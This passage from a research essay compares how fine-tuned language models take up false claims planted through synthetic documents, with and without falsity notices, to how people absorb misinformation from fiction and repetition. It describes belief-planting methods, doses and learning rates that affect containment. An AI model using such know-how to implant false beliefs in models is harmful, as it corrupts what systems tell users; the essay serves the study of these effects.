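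Some of these numbers differ between the paper's main table and its appendices. The main table gives 0.95 for distillation and 0.94 for the module on Sheeran, but an appendix gives 0.90 for both. For a version of the module trained only on short runs, the table gives 0.32 and another appendix gives 0.15. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between about 0.2 with notices and at least 0.9 with either method, but they make small differences between the methods unreliable.

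The invented dentist is the clearest test of whether a model retained the frame. Models trained with the Redwood frame named the source in 79% of their resisting answers about him, and never named it on neutral questions. They had retained both the content and its source, which readers in the story experiments often fail to do.

The frame also doesn't seem to need an unusually powerful adapter. The module at first produced adapters whose strongest effect on their input was about 12 times as large as normal. When Penman capped this effect at roughly the normal level, resistance stayed at 98% for Sheeran and 78% for the dentist. An adapter of ordinary size and strength can evidently hold a framed version of the claim, but ordinary training on marked documents doesn't produce one.

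Penman reports a related finding by Mayne and colleagues that a solution respecting the frame exists but is unstable, so further training moves the model away from it. This may be because of how training scores a model. In a marked corpus, every mention of Sheeran's gold medal comes in a document with notices. A model that predicts the claim only after a notice can fit these documents no better than one that predicts it everywhere, so training on them does not penalise the second model for repeating the claim in conversations without a notice. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

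In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any false claim that appeared in a special tag in the prompt. They trained it on documents about roughly 1,000 claims, with each claim in a tag ahead of its documents. They also added ordinary conversations without a tag, because models trained on documents alone leaked badly when the tag was absent. At the lowest of three learning rates, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level, but at the two higher rates, models came to believe the claims even without it.

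So text ahead of a document can keep a claim contained under some conditions. But their tag differs from a notice because it states the claim rather than denying it. The model also saw only about 500 documents per claim, and more documents might have broken the containment. Slocum and colleagues contained claims differently, with conversations that told the model to pretend the claim was true.

The module also doesn't solve the problem of ignored notices. Its training documents contain no notices, and the experimenter chooses which documents pass through it, so a developer who uses it has to know beforehand which texts are fictional. It can also fail without an obvious sign, because the model doesn't learn the frame when the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the module.

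### Telling real things from invented ones

Planting a claim can also change how a model treats names that have nothing to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues. It asks whether a named thing is real or fictional, supplies the opening words "It is", and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(real) = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")]

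Each name's p(real) is an average over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. One set of names was invented for the study, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and the other came from known fiction, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader. Each had a real counterpart of the same general kind; the Ondari, for example, was paired with the Irrawaddy. The score, called separation, is the average p(real) for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones. It is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that can't tell them apart at all.

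The researchers ran the test on Qwen3-8B, the same model Penman used, and on 25 versions of it, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim. These documents carried no notices.

| Names | p(real) before | p(real) after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Known fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.992 | 0.925 |

The "after" figures are averages over the 25 models. Confidence in real things hardly changed, so almost all of the loss came from models accepting invented names as real. The models remained fairly good at recognizing Hogwarts as fictional, presumably because their training data contained so much about it. The interval for invented names after training runs from 0.534 to 0.705, well below the original score.

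A model trained on one falsehood thus became more likely to accept a mineral or a river that appeared nowhere in its documents. This complicates the neutral condition, because if we take n from the original model, some of the apparent uptake of a planted claim may be a general tendency to treat unfamiliar names as real.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline could matter. Suppose a model trained on marked documents about a made-up company treats it as real in 70% of answers, and one trained on plain documents does so in 90%. If the baseline is the original model, which does so in 1%, raw leakage is 69 points and relative leakage is 0.78. If the baseline is a model trained on documents about some other false claim, which does so in 34%, raw leakage is 36 points and relative leakage is 0.64. The second baseline is fairer because it isolates what the model learned about that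 company. The 34% comes from the test above, which measures the probability of a word rather than a rate of full answers, so real figures could be quite different.

The problem is most serious for tests like Novelists and Mixed, whose subjects are all invented. It probably matters less for Sheeran, who is a real person.

Training on false documents doesn't always do this much damage. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained with tags was exposed to about 1,000 false claims, yet its separation for invented names was 0.842. The tag, the ordinary conversations and the smaller number of documents per claim could each have helped.

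### Larger models and other kinds of training

Penman provides a partly independent check on the first notice experiments, with a different model, different claims and differently worded notices. Two of the four tests rely on documents from Mayne and colleagues, but the Novelists and Mixed tests use new documents, and the notices had little effect there too.

Other researchers have used the recipe without testing notices. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, uses it to plant a claim about baking cakes and another that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had rejected. These studies use only the asserted condition, so they can't show how much a frame would have reduced uptake.

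The same limit applies to the evidence on model size. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger models absorbed them as readily as the smaller ones or more so. They saw the strongest effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on conversations because OpenAI offers no way to train it on plain documents. Greater size therefore doesn't make a model less likely to absorb claims from plain documents. Larger models might still be better at learning what a notice implies, but testing that would require an experiment that varies both size and notices.

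Both notice experiments trained adapters and left the original weights unchanged. Training the whole model could give different results, although adapter size seems to matter less than one might expect. When Slocum and colleagues used the smallest possible adapter, uptake was much lower after one pass through the documents but recovered after ten.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, any given story is a tiny part of the data, whereas fine-tuning gives a model thousands of texts on one subject in a short time. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to pretraining conditions in *FictionalQA* by continuing to train several Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text, with invented events making up 5% of the samples. The events appeared in realistic news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. To rule out guessing, the researchers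 kept only multiple-choice questions that a strong model had failed to answer without the relevant document.

The models became better at answering these questions. They learned more from varied documents than from plain lists of the same facts, even though the lists stated the facts most directly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the general style of the invented material rather than knowledge of particular facts. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed only to memorise it word for word, so the share of framed text in the mixture could change what a model learns from it. Because these documents had no labels, the experiment provides another version of a, not of f.

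Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.2% to places and characters like Hogwarts and Darth Vader being real. It had learned that they were fictional, although novels and film scripts rarely say so, probably because the web text used in pretraining includes many reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan discussions that describe these stories from the outside. A fine-tuning corpus in which every document tells the story from the inside, with a notice attached, contains almost nothing of that kind. This is only limited evidence about how models absorb false claims from fiction, because the story experiments tested whether a model rejects a character's false statement about the real world, which is different from knowing that Hogwarts is invented.

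## Matching the frame

Readers in the story experiments never learn from the text that the claim about the Atlantic is false, whereas Penman's models trained on documents that each carried a notice calling the Sheeran story untrue. People and models have therefore mostly worked under different frames, which alone could explain a gap between their leakage rates. Psychology has no settled theory for bridging that difference. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) note that no existing account explains which mechanisms let people separate fact from fiction in memory, and they propose their own framework.

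### Five frames around one claim

The table puts the false claim about the Atlantic into five different frames.

| Frame | Example | What a competent reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Story form | A narrator sails across the Atlantic, "the largest ocean in the world" | The voyage is probably invented, but the geography is probably real |
| Fiction label | "The following is a short story", above the same text | The voyage is invented, but the geography is still probably real |
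| Falsity warning | "The claim below that the Atlantic is the largest ocean is false" | The claim is false |
| Hypothesis | "Suppose that the Atlantic were the largest ocean" | Nothing definite about the claim, though "were" hints that it is false |
| Unreliable source | "My uncle, who failed geography, says the Atlantic is the largest ocean" | The claim has little support but could be true |

The falsity warning gives someone who knows no geography a good reason to reject the claim, and the uncle's grades give them a reason to be cautious. The story form and the fiction label give them hardly any reason for doubt, because realistic fiction usually gets its background right. Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, make this point with a police thriller in which the Arc de Triomphe stands in Paris and not in Berlin. They also describe a survey by Prentice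 and Gerrig (1999) in which students agreed that authors often make up information for the sake of a plot, but neither agreed nor disagreed that readers should assume fictional information is untrue. The students' neutrality on the second point seems about right for the geography in a novel.

With a hypothesis, the reader is meant to reason from a claim without accepting it. Hypotheses often appear in non-fiction, such as word problems in a maths textbook. If a problem begins "suppose a train travels from Paris to Lyon at 600 km/h", a competent reader learns nothing about the speed of French trains but can still take Paris and Lyon to be real. Of the training methods described so far, the closest to this frame is the set of conversations in which Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend a claim was true. Training on them did keep the claim contained.

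Falsity warnings vary in scope. The general warning in the 2006 experiments left readers to find the errors themselves. The notices in Penman's documents are much broader, and one describes its scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Taken literally, this would also cover true details in a Sheeran document, such as the 2024 Olympics taking place in Paris. A competent reader applies the warning only to the story about Sheeran, and a model would have to do the same to get full marks.

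Penman describes these documents as being annotated as fictional, but the notices are worded as warnings that the content is false. "This is a short story" would have been a much weaker signal of falsity.

### The frames that people and models met

Most of the human studies use realistic stories with false details that are peripheral to the plot. Most of the model studies use documents that look like news or reference works, with a falsity notice around the central claim. The materials therefore differ in how central the false information is, as well as in the frame. The neutral versions of the stories can leave out a false detail, such as the ocean's name in the sailing story, and keep the plot intact, but a Sheeran document would have little content left without the gold medal.

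Whether a claim is central or peripheral to the plot could skew the comparison in either direction. Readers may barely notice a peripheral detail and so have little to repeat later. They are more likely to notice a central claim, but they also have more reason to ask whether it is true.

The form of the documents matters too. A news report or encyclopedia entry normally presents its contents as fact, so a falsity warning above it has to cancel the presumption that they are true. That presumption is weaker for a short story. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman compared a claim told in a short story with the same claim in a factual document, so their results concern falsity warnings and leave open how much a model would take from an ordinary novel.

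Frames also differ in what counts as a failure. A person who writes "Atlantic" after the sailing story has trusted a text that gave no sign of being wrong on this point, whereas a model that says Sheeran won a gold medal does so despite an explicit denial. If each error occurred in 20% of cases, the equal rates would hide a clear difference in how well the person and the model had used the information available.

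### One text under different labels

Studies that change the label and keep the text fixed avoid most of these problems. Appel and Maleckar gave members of a British online panel a story in which a man stabs a child to death at a shopping mall. At the end, readers learn that he is a psychiatric patient who had attacked people before. One group read it as a news magazine article about real events, another as a short story from a literary magazine, and a third as a "fake story" that its author had passed off as true until someone checked it. A control group read an unrelated story by the same writer. All 186 participants then rated five statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, on a scale from 1 to 7.

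This design includes the asserted condition that the quiz studies lacked. The last column of the table applies the relative leakage formula to average ratings, dividing each group's rise over the control group by the non-fiction group's rise.

| Text | Readers | Average belief that patients are dangerous | Rise over control | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – | – |
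| Mall story as non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Mall story as fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Mall story as fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The effect was no smaller when the story was labeled fiction. The standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 1.70 for the fiction group's relative leakage, so the data are compatible with a moderate reduction but not with a label that blocks most of the effect. These figures come from attitude ratings, not rates of false answers.

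Readers evidently know what the labels mean. In a separate survey by Appel and Maleckar, 135 students rated how trustworthy they expected the source of each kind of story to be, from 1 to 5. News stories averaged 4.15, fictional stories 2.71 and fake stories 1.70.

The belief Appel and Maleckar measured may explain part of the result. Readers learn from a fiction label that this killing didn't happen, but not whether psychiatric patients are dangerous. Even a real killing would be poor evidence that they are, so a careful reader would hardly change their mind under either label. This leaves open why the story changed readers' beliefs so much in both conditions.

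Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, found a similar result without a story. They had 392 students read a speech that argued for an unwelcome position, labeled either as a real event or as a dramatic creation. The speech was no more persuasive when labeled as fact. When the topic had no stated bearing on readers' own lives, the fact label did make some of them more critical, mainly those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This suggests that two labels could be equally persuasive because readers may trust a factual text more but also check its arguments harder, which would reduce uptake in the asserted condition.

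Appel and Maleckar list several earlier studies in which stories were equally persuasive whether they were labeled fiction or non-fiction. In one of them, by Green and Brock (2000), even introducing the mall story as a dream made no difference. *Amazing but true*, a study of how truth labels affect readers' enjoyment, suggests instead that people rely more on factual stories when they update their ideas about reality. The evidence for equal persuasion is stronger, but it mostly concerns attitudes, so it doesn't show that people would write "Atlantic" as often after a novel as after a textbook.

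If a label changes little, f is close to a, and relative leakage is close to 1. People would then be at or near the top of the scale for fiction labels, even where raw leakage is small. If a model absorbed a story labelled as fiction exactly as it would absorb a news report, it would be accurate to say that the model ignored the label, but this wouldn't be peculiar to models, since Appel and Maleckar's readers did about the same.

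### When readers know a story is false

The closest human parallel to Penman's notices in these studies is the "fake" label. Readers saw it before the story, which it described as entirely a lie, and a second page repeated the word "fake" in bold capitals. The story still moved their beliefs well above the control group's. Its effect was significantly smaller than under the fiction label. The rise relative to the non-fiction version was 0.63, which suggests that the fake label blocked about a third of the effect. But the interval is wide, from about 0.20 to 1.06, and the direct difference between the fake and non-fiction groups wasn't statistically significant.

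The average combines readers who responded differently to the label. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the story was clearly less persuasive when labelled a fake than when labelled non-fiction. In Appel and Maleckar's regression, the estimated gap was almost 0.9 points for readers one standard deviation above the average on this trait, while the label made no reliable difference for readers one standard deviation below it. A human baseline for falsity warnings therefore depends on how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, as it does on their age.

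The label may also have worked partly by reducing readers' absorption in the story. Readers of the "fake" version reported being less absorbed than readers of the other two, and a statistical analysis linked this to their smaller change in belief compared with readers of the fiction version. If people read less attentively because a text is fake, their leakage falls even if they have not rejected any particular claim. This is a milder form of the problem with forgotten claims. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes a model skim a document because it begins with a notice.

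Some psychologists explain such effects by assuming that readers automatically believe every assertion they read, even one labelled as false, and have to make an effort to reject it afterwards. Green and Donahue (2011) describe this view in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, their study of stories that people read as factual and then found out to be false. Such readers may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to. Appel and Maleckar cite competing work by Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), who hold that background knowledge lets people validate information quickly and efficiently as they read.

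The two views make different predictions about well-known facts. If people automatically check claims against what they know, they should immediately reject the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. Fazio and colleagues found that prior knowledge gave no protection, which is hard to reconcile with automatic checking, at least when people are following a plot. The finding doesn't prove that belief is automatic, since people can repeat a story's error without believing it.

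The scope of the warning matters most in comparing people with models. The "fake" label denies that a particular killing took place, while the questionnaire asks about psychiatric patients in general. Penman's notices deny the same claim that the test questions ask about. A competent reader therefore has more reason to discount a Sheeran document than the mall story, so if models used warnings as well as people do, their relative leakage should be lower than 0.63. In the Sheeran test it was close to 1. This is weak evidence that fine-tuned models make less use of a falsity warning than people do, because the human interval just reaches 1 and because people gave ratings after a single story, while models answered questions after thousands of documents.

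### Stories, lists and fantasy settings

In the two experiments of *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, participants repeated more errors after reading them in a list of sentences than in a coherent story, although they found the story more engaging. If the lists are treated as the asserted condition, relative leakage from the stories was below 1.

A story encourages people to connect events into a whole, so they may pay less attention to details such as the name of an ocean. This could explain why the stories misled readers less than the lists did, even if readers didn't discount the stories as fiction. The researchers tested this explanation by having participants fill in missing letters as they read, which forces attention onto individual words. The task increased suggestibility after stories but had no effect after lists. Stories therefore seem to have protected readers partly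 by making them less likely to take in the errors.

That protection would probably shrink if the false claim were the point of the story, as it is in the documents used to train models. Comparing models with people who read stories with peripheral errors could therefore make people look better at handling fiction than they are. Lists had no such advantage for the models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained, but those lists were compared with many varied documents about each fact, while a human participant reads one story.

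The setting of a story also matters. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed correct, false and neutral statements in realistic or unrealistic stories, then gave readers a general knowledge test. Readers used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic stories. Accounts of the size of this effect differ. The Conversation's *Writing's power to deceive* reports that fantasy stories had "much less effect" on readers' knowledge, while Braasch, Blair and Kreuz call implausible settings "mildly effective".

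Readers might store the information separately while reading, or they might recall it during the test and then reject it because it came from a fantasy. *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?*, an undergraduate thesis (Vaisarova, 2014), found signs that people evaluate the information at least partly after retrieving it, based on what they think of the genre. A model could do something similar only if it had kept a link between the claim and the kind of text it came from. Penman's models trained on notices mostly showed no sign of such a link.

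### Narrators who can't be trusted

Some of the clearest numbers come from attributing a story to an unreliable source. Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2023), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, adapted two stories used by Marsh and colleagues, including the one about the ocean voyage. Some narrators claimed to have a good memory and serious habits, while others admitted to being forgetful and careless. In the first experiment, 72 students gave the story's error in 40.6% of answers after a reliable narrator and 32.3% after an unreliable one. The rate was 4.6% after neutral versions of the same facts.

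Raw leakage was therefore about 36 points with the reliable narrator and 28 with the unreliable one, so roughly three quarters of the effect remained when the narrator was unreliable. This ratio measures the effect of adding an unreliable narrator within fiction, not relative leakage in the usual sense, because the reliable narrator is also a fictional character.

The two stories in the average also gave different results. In one, the unreliable narrator was an inattentive medical student who got medical facts wrong, and her unreliability lowered the error rate by 13.9 points. In the voyage story, the unreliable narrator was more eccentric, and the difference was only 2.8 points. Houghton and colleagues suspect that readers respond to a lack of expertise more than to an odd personality. When they wrote a new story that stressed the narrator's expertise or lack of it throughout, the error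 rates were 53.4% with the expert narrator and 39.4% with the inexpert one. A further experiment, with line-by-line reading and quick true-or-false judgments, also found a difference (70.9% and 57.6%).

A narrator's mistakes seem to matter less than such descriptions. Houts had narrators make two absurd errors, such as saying that the Pilgrims sailed on the Titanic, before the statement that readers would be tested on. The errors had an effect only when that statement was correct, and readers then learned less from it. Outside fiction, a label alone can affect belief. Houts describes a study by Henkel and Mattson (2011) in which people believed little-known claims more often when the book or website they came from was labelled as reliable.

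The evidence on models doesn't yet match these experiments. The attributions Slocum and colleagues tried made no difference to uptake, but none named a source that a reader would distrust. Penman cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showing that models implicitly learn to give more weight to information from sources that appear reliable. Models may therefore be able to use a source's reputation but not a notice. A fair test would attribute the same claim to a trusted source in one set of documents and to a discredited one in another, without stating in either that the claim is false.

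### Three hard cases

Suppose a realistic novel mentions that a diplomat flew to Sydney, the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra. The novel's form gives readers no reason to doubt its geography, and a fiction label on the cover wouldn't help them, since they already know that the diplomat is invented. The error is also close to the truth, and Marsh and Yang (2017) note that people often overlook such errors but tolerate errors less as they become more blatant. Houts gives an example from research by Hinze and colleagues (2014), in which readers were more easily misled by the claim that Oswald shot Lincoln than by the claim that Andrew Johnson did. If a reader of the novel later answers "Sydney" on a quiz, that is leakage by any of the measures used here. The matching document for a model would be a novel with the same error and no notice.

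When dropped stones fall upwards in a fantasy novel, the author isn't claiming anything about real stones. A reader who answers "upwards" to a question about the novel is right, but the same answer to a question about the real world would be an extraordinary case of leakage. The inverse cube law of gravity that Slocum and colleagues planted is also false, but they presented it in documents about the real world. Genre is a useful guide to the laws of a story's world, but a poor guide to whether its incidental facts are true. For example, a wizard in a fantasy might correctly explain that lightning can fuse sand into glass, and a reader who dismissed the whole book would miss this.

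Satirical news comes closest to the documents used in the model experiments. A satirical item looks like a news report and puts its false claim in the headline, and the sign that it is a joke may lie outside the text, in the publication's name. Readers who recognize the publication get something close to a falsity warning for the event, although the politicians and institutions in the item are usually real. Other readers have effectively read the asserted version. An experimenter would have to ask participants whether they thought they were reading satire or real news, or the results would mix f with a.

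In the master's thesis *Medium of mass misinformation*, Lin (2022) found that repetition raised people's ratings of truth for satirical headlines as well as real ones. Satirical headlines could be a better human comparison for Penman's documents than stories about sea voyages, and they are short enough to show many times.

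## Matching exposure, prior knowledge and delay

A person may see a satirical headline once or twice, while a model trained on similar items would usually process thousands of them. Even if the frames were identical, the two leakage rates would reflect this difference in dose, meaning how often the planted claim appears and in how many different texts. They would also reflect differences in prior knowledge and in what happened between exposure and the test.

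### How much a model reads about one claim

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 plain documents about a claim. Models typically began to take up the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, uptake measured by direct questions was already high for subtle claims and claims about earlier events, while uptake of egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

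The documents average about 500 tokens. If a token is 0.75 of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one document takes a minute and a half, so

reading time in hours = number of documents / 40

| Documents | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 187,500 | 12.5 hours |
| 2,000 | 1 million | 750,000 | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 3.75 million | 250 hours |
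| 40,000 | 20 million | 15 million | 1,000 hours |

Uptake therefore emerged after the equivalent of 50 to 250 hours of reading about a single claim, or about 42 to 208 hours for someone who reads 300 words a minute. A participant in a story experiment spends a few seconds on the sentence about the Atlantic and perhaps reads it twice.

This calculation shows how far apart the experiments are, but it can't convert exposure in one into equivalent exposure in the other. The effect of a document on a model also depends on the learning rate, which helps explain why six short texts were enough for each of Penman's invented novelists. A document count therefore means little without the learning rate and the number of passes through the documents.

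The variety of the documents matters less than one might expect, at least for quiz-like questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and used fewer different documents, repeating each one more often. Uptake of the more plausible claims didn't fall. For one egregious claim, uptake on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they trained the model on 20 passes through 2,000 documents instead of one pass through 40,000. In another experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made models much better at applying the claim in other tasks.

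### What repetition does to people

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants see statements that they probably don't know to be true or false, then rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. If ratings follow a bell curve and people call a statement true when their rating passes a fixed point, a shift of this size would raise the share who call it true from 50% to about 64%, or from 5% to about 10%.

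The effect was smaller for headlines (0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (0.41). Many training documents imitate news reports, so the headline figure may be more relevant to them. Rewording statements without changing their meaning doesn't seem to weaken the effect, which was at least as large as for exact repetitions, though only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements.

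General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, and warnings just before the test changed it even less. This agrees with the story experiments, but there is less evidence than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), reviewers of the article's first version pointed out that many older papers don't make clear whether participants received a warning. In the final version, Ye and colleagues had this information for 204 effect sizes at exposure and 107 at test, and estimated the missing values statistically. They also cite an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning before exposure reduced the effect.

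Asking people to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it worked much better. The effect was then only 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read or listened. Pressing a key at each error helped story readers in a similar way.

Signs that a particular statement was false had the largest influence, but that influence varied with the kind of sign. Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* (2026) gives the effect of repetition for each kind. A negative number means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

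| Sign that the statement is false | Effect of repetition | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A "false" label | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| A source that participants know to be wrong | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Correction straight after a judgment | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
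| Correction after all the statements or just before the test | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

The label is the closest parallel to the notices in Penman's documents, and it did not reliably reduce the effect. The estimate rests on only five effect sizes, and its interval includes both no reduction and complete removal of the effect. The late corrections worked best, but they are a poor match for a notice in a model's training data, because someone who learns just before the test which statements were false has had little time to forget the correction.

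People may also discount repetition when they know that most of what they are reading is false. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint, reports an experiment with 4,947 participants in which the illusory truth effect was substantially smaller among mostly false statements than among mostly true ones. Ye and colleagues compared studies and found no relationship between the share of true statements and the size of the effect. But those studies differed in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence because it varied the share deliberately. The experiment's result matters here because a corpus of marked documents is an extremely unreliable source.

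### From one showing to 27

Ye and colleagues didn't analyse the number of repetitions, so their average can't show how belief grows as a statement is repeated more often. Most experiments in this field use three repetitions or fewer, but Hassan and Barber (2021) used up to 27 in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. Their 57 participants saw trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rated their truth a week later on a scale from 1 to 6.

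| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Differences beyond nine showings weren't statistically significant. The researchers used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving anyone with a false belief, but they cite earlier work in which repetition had the same effect on unfamiliar true and false statements.

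Even at the highest dose, people spent less than two minutes with each statement. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, but we can't extend that curve to the doses that models receive. A logarithmic curve fitted to the five averages would reach the top of the scale at roughly 660 showings, well short of 2,000. The ratings had also already begun to level off after nine showings.

People may also become suspicious when a claim is repeated many times. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but readers also trusted the speaker less and saw the message as an attempt to persuade them. Someone who had to read 2,000 articles about Ed Sheeran's gold medal would probably become suspicious too.

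### Years of television

Television viewers come much closer to the models in total hours. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation analysis to study how far heavy viewing shapes people's beliefs about the real world. According to museum.tv's *Audience Research*, it concerns the most stable and repetitive patterns on television, especially in drama. At three hours a day, a viewer reaches 50 to 250 hours in about 17 to 83 days.

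*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an overall effect of 0.107. If read as a correlation, this means viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in beliefs. If viewing and strength of belief both followed bell curves, about 53% of people who watch more than the median would hold the belief more strongly than the median, compared with 47% of those who watch less. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) later analysed 66 samples and found a similar effect of 0.123 for social media use.

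These correlations are a weak match for a training experiment. Nobody assigned the viewers to watch more or less, and anxious people may stay at home and watch more television. Viewers see news as well as drama, so the figure doesn't isolate fiction. The beliefs measured are usually general impressions, such as how dangerous the world is, rather than answers to questions about a planted claim.

The small correlation isn't good evidence that people resist high doses either. Light viewers also watch television and talk to heavy viewers, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. If television had convinced everyone equally, the correlation would be zero.

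### Models after a few exposures

Some model experiments present a text few enough times that a person could read it as often. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 texts, which ranged from true facts to randomly ordered words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "haggis". In a separate run for each text, the researchers added it to ordinary training data, usually as one of eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also called polluted water and human skin vermilion.

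Sun and colleagues measured this spread by averaging a ratio over prompts on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand:

priming score = average of (probability of keyword after training / probability before)

The score was high mainly for texts in which the model had assigned the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000. This pattern was already clear after three presentations, even when the text appeared only once every 20 batches.

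A person can easily read a text three times, but the priming score measures the relative rise in a word's probability, not an uptake rate. If the probability of "vermilion" rises a hundredfold from one in a million, it is still one in 10,000, and few users would see the word. The score also measures spillover to prompts on topics the text never discussed, so it doesn't show whether the model accepted the text's claim. The texts carried no notices, and how strongly three presentations affect the model again depends on the learning rate. The experiment does show that a model can change measurably long before it has read thousands of documents.

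### Choosing a dose for the comparison

Heavy training can hide a frame's effect by pushing both f and a close to 100%. An invented dose curve shows how gradually this happens. Suppose that n is zero and that uptake after D plain documents is D / (D + 4,000). Suppose also that documents marked with a notice have the same effect as half as many plain ones. These assumptions give the following results.

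| Documents | a | f | Relative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 6% | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 91% | 83% | 0.92 |

The notice is equally effective in every row. The ratio changes because 20,000 plain documents are enough to make the invented model treat almost every claim as true.

This could explain some of the high relative leakage in the notice experiments, but probably not all of it. In Penman's Sheeran test, uptake after plain documents was about 78%, excluding incoherent answers. On the invented curve, a notice that halved the effect of each document would have lowered uptake to about 64%. Penman found no drop, and the margins of error are narrow enough that a 14-point drop would have been visible. A differently shaped curve would give a different prediction, so a real test needs to measure uptake at several doses, with and without notices.

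No number of documents corresponds to one reading of a story, so it makes more sense to match people and the model on the effect of plain text than on the amount of text. If reading a claim in a factual article raises people's uptake by 20 points, the experimenter can look for the number of plain documents that raises the model's uptake by the same amount, then train a fresh model on that number of marked documents. When this rise, a − n, is equal for people and the model, raw and relative leakage must rank them in the same order.

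### What each already knew

The dose needed also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each of their 24 claims and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. On most tests, the logarithm of this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in uptake between claims after fine-tuning (r² near 0.6). The model's own 1-to-10 plausibility ratings predicted uptake less well.

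Part of this relationship is almost automatic, because the researchers predicted uptake after training rather than the rise from n. A model that tends to give a false answer before training will probably still tend to give it afterwards, even if the documents have no effect. The r² therefore overstates how well plausibility predicts what the documents add.

Sun and colleagues found what appears to be the opposite effect, with surprising texts affecting unrelated answers more than unsurprising ones did. But a claim can be hard to plant and still affect unrelated answers. Learning a surprising text may require larger changes to the model, which also affect its answers to other prompts. In their tests, memorization and this spillover rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the cause remains unclear.

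Starting beliefs also affect how large an effect experiments can detect in people. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, found that repetition increased belief in every kind of statement, although the observed effect was largest for ambiguous ones. This can happen because, in the bell-curve example, the same shift of 0.37 standard deviations adds 14 points for a statement that half of people believe, 5 points for one that 5% believe and only about 0.2 points for one that 0.1% believe.

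A claim can therefore be easy for a model and hard for people, as the Sheeran story may be. Using the same questions for both doesn't solve this. Experimenters need to measure n separately for people and the model, then choose claims for which the two rates are similar.

*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes an open collection of individual judgments from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. Any ratings it includes of statements that participants hadn't seen before could provide a first estimate of how plausible people find those statements. Researchers could then ask a model to rate the same statements.

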